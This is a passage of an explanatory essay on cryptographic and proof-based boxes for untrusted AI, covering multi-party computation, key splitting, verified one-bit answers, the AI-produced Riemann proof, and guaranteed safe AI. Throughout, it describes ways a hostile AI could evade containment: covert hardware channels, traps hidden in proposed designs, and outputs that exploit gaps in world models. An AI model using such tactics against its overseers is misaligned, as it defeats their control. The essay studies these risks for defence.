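Using several machines avoids these limits. In July 2026, Terrisse's *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, a technique cryptographers have known since the 1980s. The operators split every number in the AI's program into shares and send them to at least three computers. No single share reveals anything about the number, but the computers can work together to calculate with the shares.

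Suppose one of the secret numbers is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The operators pick a random slope, such as 30, and draw the line 5 + 30x. Computer A gets its height at x = 1, B at x = 2 and C at x = 3. One point fits a line through any starting value, so it says nothing about the 5. Two points determine the line and reveal the secret. The operators share a second secret, 8, in the same way with the line 8 + 20x:

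| Secret | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 65 | 95 |
| 8 | 28 | 48 | 68 |
| Sum | 63 | 12 | 62 |
| Product | 71 | 90 | 97 |

To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two shares. The results lie on a new line, and A and B can recover its starting value as 2 × 63 − 12 = 114, which is 13 modulo 101.

To multiply two numbers, each computer multiplies its shares of them. The results lie on a parabola, so recovering the answer takes all three results: 3 × 71 − 3 × 90 + 97 = 40. Another multiplication would produce a curve that three points can't determine, so the computers exchange messages after each multiplication to put the result back on a line. They add a random number that none of them knows, reveal the disguised total, and then subtract the random number using shares of it that lie on a line.

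Terrisse's safety argument resembles Christiano's but needs no hardness assumption. Each computer receives only random numbers. If the AI could make computer A overheat, someone watching A would learn something about the AI, which is mathematically impossible. Two computers wouldn't be enough, because they can't compute AND without leaking information.

The guarantee fails if two of the three computers pool their shares. With five computers, the operators can use curves that tolerate two dishonest computers. This basic version also assumes that everyone follows the protocol, though the original designs include extra steps to handle parties who don't.

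Hardware leaks are more of a problem here than with homomorphic encryption. Emissions from one computer are harmless, but a listener who picked up useful signals from two could reconstruct the AI's data. Anything that combines the signals, such as a shared power supply, might also respond to that data. Terrisse recommends separate shielded sites at least a kilometre apart, since researchers have confirmed covert channels over up to 87.5 metres.

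#### The price of distance

As a demonstration, Terrisse ran the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can in principle carry out any computation. The version that ran on shares was only three times slower than the plain one, but all three sets of shares were on the same computer, so messages took almost no time.

Light needs about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre. Multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a message, but a billion that each need the previous result would add about 55 minutes of signal delay over that distance. Real systems also have to send a lot of data. Kanpak and Unat cite PUMA, a 2023 system based on secret sharing that, according to its title, runs a language model with 7 billion parameters in five minutes. That is much faster than Kanpak and Unat's estimate for generating a token under homomorphic encryption,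 but still tens of thousands of times slower than running such a model unencrypted.

### Who holds the key

One of Christiano's readers pointed out that whoever holds the decryption key might be tempted to decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity, and that answer could be the message the test was meant to stop. Christiano hoped to destroy the full key and keep a limited one that could decrypt only answers that had passed the test, but he hadn't worked out how to make such a key.

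Christiano later identified program obfuscation as a more natural tool. It lets people run a program without learning how it works, so the operators could hide the key inside a program that releases only approved answers. He expected this to be even slower than homomorphic encryption. He still thinks the cryptography in the 2010 post is sound but no longer endorses the proposal.

The larger objection is that a working box would give the key-holders too much power. They alone would decide whether anyone uses a very capable AI, and for what. They could also decrypt the AI and run it for their own purposes. A company or government with that much control might be as dangerous as the AI.

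The usual reply is to split the key, like the secrets above, so that several holders must agree to decrypt. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being willing to misuse the AI. If any three of five holders can decrypt, and their decisions are independent, the risk of misuse falls from 10% with a single holder to about 0.9%. The system also keeps working if two holders lose their shares. Requiring all five would make misuse even harder, but any one of them could then block a legitimate result.

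Splitting the key adds little work, because the holders only have to work together to decrypt the final bit. Choosing the holders is harder. Five employees of one company may face the same pressure, so they don't provide five independent safeguards. Holders in rival countries would be more independent, but their governments would have to agree on the test, the public key and who runs the computers. In multi-party computation, the parties that hold the shares have the same power as the key holders, since enough of them together can reconstruct the whole AI.

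Terrisse also raised the concern that efficient homomorphic encryption would help people train a dangerous AI in secret. They could rent a cloud company's processors, and the company couldn't tell what it was running. Homomorphic encryption is still too slow for this, so any advance that made the encrypted box practical would also make secret training easier.

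## What a few verified bits are good for

A working box is worth guarding only if people have useful questions to ask it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob calls even the final design useless because he can't see how a checker's verdicts on theorems would save the world.

### Why Bob calls the box useless

Bob judges each design by whether it makes possible a pivotal act, an act that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* gives the example of destroying all the world's graphics processors. Fischer takes the example from Yudkowsky, who called it a mild overestimate of the power needed.

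Bob sets the standard this high because a smaller improvement may only delay catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds an AI that destroys humanity. The chance of surviving 20 years is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A technology that halved the yearly risk would raise this to about 36%, but the chance of surviving 50 years would still be only about 8%, and the odds would keep falling until someone ended the yearly risk.

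Bob's argument goes as follows:

1. The complete system might be safe, because it reveals only whether the AI proved a theorem that people had chosen.
2. Researchers seldom have such a theorem ready. At MIRI, most of the work goes into thinking up theorems. Bob says its researchers have almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted while still wondering whether it was provable, except for perhaps seven days at a time. Had they always owned the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by a week or a month.
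3. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems, for example about a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors that keep its goals. Bob replies that the AI could then hide a trap in the design, such as a weakness to blackmail. Choosing what to propose gives it a rich channel again.
4. The box is therefore either safe and of little help against other AIs, or helpful and no longer safe.

Bob's claim about theorems is about one small institute that does unusually abstract work. Engineers and programmers often know exactly what they want to prove, so the claim needs testing in other fields.

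Yudkowsky now makes a broader argument with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. An AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete, they write, is "safe, but useless". If people want new technology from it, somebody has to follow instructions that no human fully understands, and the AI can then act through that person. They conclude that people lose the safety as soon as they use the AI. They also think the debate is out of date, because companies now connect their AIs to the internet and to customers' email, and a company that held back would lose to a more reckless one.

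That conclusion is too strong for a verified bit. An AI that can only confirm a true statement or stay silent still affects the world, and it can steer people a little by choosing when to stay silent, but it can't make them build something they don't understand. The argument is much stronger against an AI that outputs inventions. The disagreement therefore depends on how much valuable work people can turn into exact questions.

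### Fischer's list of uses

Fischer was answering a three-part argument of Yudkowsky's. Nobody has solved the alignment problem, nobody can carry out a pivotal act with only an unaligned AI, and so sooner or later somebody will run an unaligned AI that destroys humanity. Fischer disputes the claim about pivotal acts, and rates several uses of a box that gives verified answers:

| Use | Is it possible? | Is it pivotal? |
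|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security holes, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Improving the AI's own design | Probably | No |
| Finding algorithms that people can understand | Unclear | Maybe |

None of these uses is both likely to work and likely to be pivotal. People can already write exact specifications for theorems and many programs, but proving those theorems or writing those programs wouldn't stop anyone from building an AI. Nobody has yet written an exact specification for a technology that would. Fischer lists these uses to illustrate how much such a box could change, and doesn't claim to know how to carry out a pivotal act with it.

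The uses in the first row could bring the operators money and influence. Fischer warns that these uses could also make matters worse, because news of such a capability would probably attract more investment in AI.

#### Molecular machines

Mathematical laws describe physics and chemistry, so Fischer hopes people could specify a molecular machine mathematically and then extract a design through the box. Fischer doesn't claim to know how hard writing the specification would be, or how much of the design work this would leave to the AI.

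Protein design is a milder version of the problem. Designers use computer models to predict which proteins will attach tightly to a chosen target. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an AI that sped up more than 30 such models about fourfold in just under four weeks. The company also announced a design competition with laboratory tests for over 5,000 proteins.

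The tests matter because a good prediction doesn't prove a protein will bind. A checker inside a box could run the prediction program and confirm a high score, but a hostile AI could look for a protein that scores well and doesn't bind. To find out whether the protein binds, people would have to make it, which requires letting the design out of the box.

#### What the AI has to know

Designing hardware raises a different difficulty, because an AI in the strictest isolation that Dalrymple describes learns nothing that depends on our world. To design a better processor, it would need to know how today's factories work, which tools they use and what customers want.

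People can separate out some mathematical pieces of a larger project for the AI to solve. For example, they can give it a circuit and ask for a layout whose total wire length is below some limit. An AI with fewer restrictions could take on the whole project, including the factory, so stricter isolation leaves an AI with fewer uses.

#### Algorithms that people can read

Training a neural network means adjusting its numbers to reduce its loss, a score for how badly it does on the training examples. The trained network usually works but is very hard to understand. Fischer suggests asking the box to minimise the same loss over a different set of programs, such as short ones built from separate modules. If the operators ask for the alphabetically first of the programs with the lowest loss, only one program qualifies, so the AI can't choose one for its own purposes.

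That program could still be dangerous, because it might do well on the training examples and behave badly elsewhere, like any program selected for its score. People would have to read it to find out, so the method works only if they can define a set of programs that are readable and good enough at the task. Fischer hopes such a program might carry out a pivotal act safely, but assumes that the definition exists.

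### What followed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alice's example has now been tried outside the dialogue. The day after Alpöge released the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two tools confirmed that the file proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted it. They ran on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

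The operators of a box could do nearly all of this automatically, but dozens of strangers couldn't repeat it afterwards because the proof would have been destroyed.

#### What a bare "provable" would have given

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of theorems start by assuming the hypothesis. These theorems depend only on the hypothesis being true, so if ZF is consistent, a 1 from Alice's box would have settled them all at once.

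One such result is a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller described in 1976. It is certain to be right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, is true. To test a number n, a computer runs a short calculation with each whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)². If n isn't prime and the hypothesis is true, at least one of these calculations will reveal that n isn't prime. A 300-digit number takes just under a million calculations.

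One verified bit confirming the broader hypothesis would have made Miller's result unconditional. Programs would have changed little, because programmers already used a faster randomized version of his test with a tiny chance of error, and mathematicians had found a different fast test that needs no unproved hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers the broader hypothesis, but operators who had asked only about the original hypothesis would have learned nothing about Miller's test. Yates expects no sudden new technology from the proof.

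#### What the bit would have left out

Nobody can yet explain the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A shorter version in ordinary language might help, but Alpöge hasn't published one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 pages a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary.

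Mathematicians can study and discuss a proof, which they couldn't do if a system output only a 1. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about that proof.

The announcement also disrupted human work on the hypothesis. Hours later, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who claims to prove the hypothesis without AI. According to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, and the plan had been to spend another year improving it and showing it to experts. News that a box had output a 1 might have caused the same rush. Masullo would also have learned from it that the goal was within reach, which is useful when deciding whether to spend another year on a proof.

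#### The Fields medallists' objection

Ten weeks before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major open problems but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark. The Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) explains their reasoning. They see solving problems as a means to understanding and a rough measure of it. A famous problem is usually solved with a new idea, which mathematicians then explain and simplify until students can learn it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which such ideas develop.

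Alice's box would produce such verdicts and destroy everything people might get ideas from. If the goal of mathematics is understanding, the box doesn't achieve it, even when every bit is correct.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the medallists' account. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that groups of mathematicians can interpret an AI's proofs afterwards, as they do with long proofs by people. This is a good defence of publishing AI-written proofs, but it doesn't apply to a box that destroys them.

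The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) complained that AI companies put technical validity above accountability and understanding, and that scientists would come to depend on machines those companies control. It also said that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. About three hours later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. Their checks answer the doubt about correctness but not the complaint about dependence, and that dependence would be worse with a box that only its operators could inspect.

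De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand. By their definition, Alice's checker never receives a proof, but this would only change what people call its input, and a 1 would be just as reliable.

The case supports Bob on the question he asked. People now have a complete proof of Alice's theorem, which is more than her box would have released, and it gives nobody a way to stop a dangerous AI. Another critic of boxed AI has observed that no proposed solution to the alignment problem needs a conjecture to be proved first. But mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis for its place in number theory, and a theorem chosen for its practical use might do more.

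### When the proved property is the benefit

Many such theorems come from software security, where a programmer often knows the statement in advance, for example that no input can make a program misuse its memory. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

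The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. There are about 10^241 different 100-byte inputs, and a machine that tried a million a second would get through about 3 × 10^13 in a year.

The proofs described in Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) are together more than ten times as long as the Riemann proof, which mathematicians complain they can't read. People who use a software library mainly want to know that it is safe, and they can learn that from one verified bit, so they have little reason to read a proof about it.

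#### How the library proofs would fit in a box

This task suits Alice's design well. People wrote the libraries before the AI saw them, so the AI can't hide anything in the code. The operators can also get evidence for either answer. If an input of limited size causes a crash within a limited time, that input is a certificate, and the checker can confirm it by running the program. If no such input exists, the prover can submit a formal proof. If the prover submits neither, the operators can see that it has failed to answer.

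Repairs are harder to extract safely. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases patched them before proving the rest. A patch from a hostile AI would be new code that the AI had chosen. The operators could instead extract the alphabetically first input that causes a crash, find the fault themselves, write a patch and ask again. This would be more work for them, but nobody would run code written by the AI.

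#### How far the proofs go

The proofs also have limits. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but a program that uses the library in another way may still have problems. Software that never crashes can also fail to do its job, as a login program would if it accepted every password.

The main obstacle to this kind of work has been the labor it takes. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, which few projects could spare. An AI that writes the proofs removes much of that labor, and it doesn't have to be honest, because a checker verifies the proofs. But Claude did the work without being confined in a box like Alice's. The project shows that verified bits can be useful, but the case for confining the prover still depends on how dangerous people think it is.

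Anthropic's reason for the project was that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. Proofs that close those bugs would leave criminals and hostile AIs fewer ways into computers. Bob could answer that this is only one contribution among many, since people could still build a dangerous AI on perfectly secure machines. Even so, a lower yearly risk gives researchers more time to find a way to build AI safely. Verified software is valuable if they use that time well, even though it isn't pivotal.

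### Specifying more of what people want

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to apply proof far beyond software libraries. They argue that even the most intelligent AI can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so people should require proofs from the machines and institutions that a dangerous AI would need.

Their basic component is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The computer checks the proof before it runs the program. The checker can be very small. One for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes about 300 lines of Python. Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof. "Provable contracts" would extend the rule to physical actions, so a drone or robot would need a proof that its next action was allowed. Further contracts would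 govern who may change the rules.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to terrorists who want an AI to design a virus and spread it with drones. The design program wouldn't release a molecule without a proof that it was safe for people. The DNA synthesizer wouldn't make the molecule without a proof, and the drones wouldn't take off without one. Graphics processors would run only certified AI programs, and factories would sell processors only after their own safety checks.

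Such a system might achieve the goal of a pivotal act through regulation. If every powerful processor ran only certified programs, nobody could run a dangerous AI on one, and no single group would have to destroy anything. Each processor would use the proof to make a one-bit decision about whether to run the program. But every manufacturer would have to comply, and someone would have to replace or disable the processors already in use. A more reckless competitor, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, could undo the scheme by building processors without the check.

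#### Who writes the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and in 2023 they thought the hardest parts were writing the code and proving it correct. The 123 libraries suggest that the proofs, at least, are becoming much easier. If so, the specification now accounts for a larger share of the difficulty.

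Even a specification that is easy to write can miss an attack. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an intruder who talks a guard into revealing a password has valid credentials, so a system proven to meet this specification would still be open to social engineering. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is far harder to formalise, and propose starting with computer security, privacy and critical infrastructure.

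*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, organises such proposals around three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

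Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's central idea is a gatekeeper, a system that lets another AI act only within limits the gatekeeper can verify.

Unlike Alice's box, these plans need a world model. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs no description of the physical world because the hypothesis is about numbers, but proving that a molecule is harmless requires a description of the human body.

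### Proofs about an unproved model

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can prove that a world model matches reality. A proof can establish only what follows from the model, so people have to check the model itself by observation.

Consider a proof that a delivery drone will never cross a fence. The model says that the drone flies at no more than 10 metres per second and can slow down by at least 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is then at most

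10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres.

A controller that brakes 30 metres from the fence therefore stops in time, and a checker can confirm this. If a strong tailwind reduces the braking to 1.5 metres per second every second, the drone needs about 33 metres to stop and crosses the fence. The proof contains no mistake, and a better checker wouldn't have helped.

seL4's proof of confidentiality has the same gap, since its hardware model is incomplete. A processor is a machine that people designed in detail. A model of a city, an economy or a human immune system would leave out far more.

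One reply is to use a cautious model, assuming only that the drone slows by at least 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is then at most 50 metres, so a controller that brakes at 50 metres is safe in the tailwind too. The drone loses some of the space it could have used, but the proof now covers a range of conditions instead of depending on an exact prediction. Engineers can also have the drone measure its own braking and land as soon as the measurements fall outside the model.

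This works well if the engineers know which quantities matter and can measure them. They know that wind affects drones, so they can set a cautious limit for it, but they can't set a limit or build a monitor for an effect that nobody has thought of.

A hostile AI makes the problem worse, because it could search for designs that satisfy the model and fail outside it. If asked for a drone controller under a specification that doesn't mention the battery, it might supply one that always stops the drone before the fence but slowly overheats the battery. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people would want to verify that an invention does what was promised "and nothing else". A proof can show that it does what was promised, but to cover "nothing else", the specification would have to list every harmful effect or limit the machine so tightly that few effects are possible.

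Tegmark and Omohundro's system also has several barriers. If each barrier fails to stop one attack in ten and the failures are independent, an attack that has to get past four of them succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. But if all four use the same model of which molecules are dangerous, a virus that the model fails to flag will get past all of them, and an attack's chance of success could be as high as one in ten.
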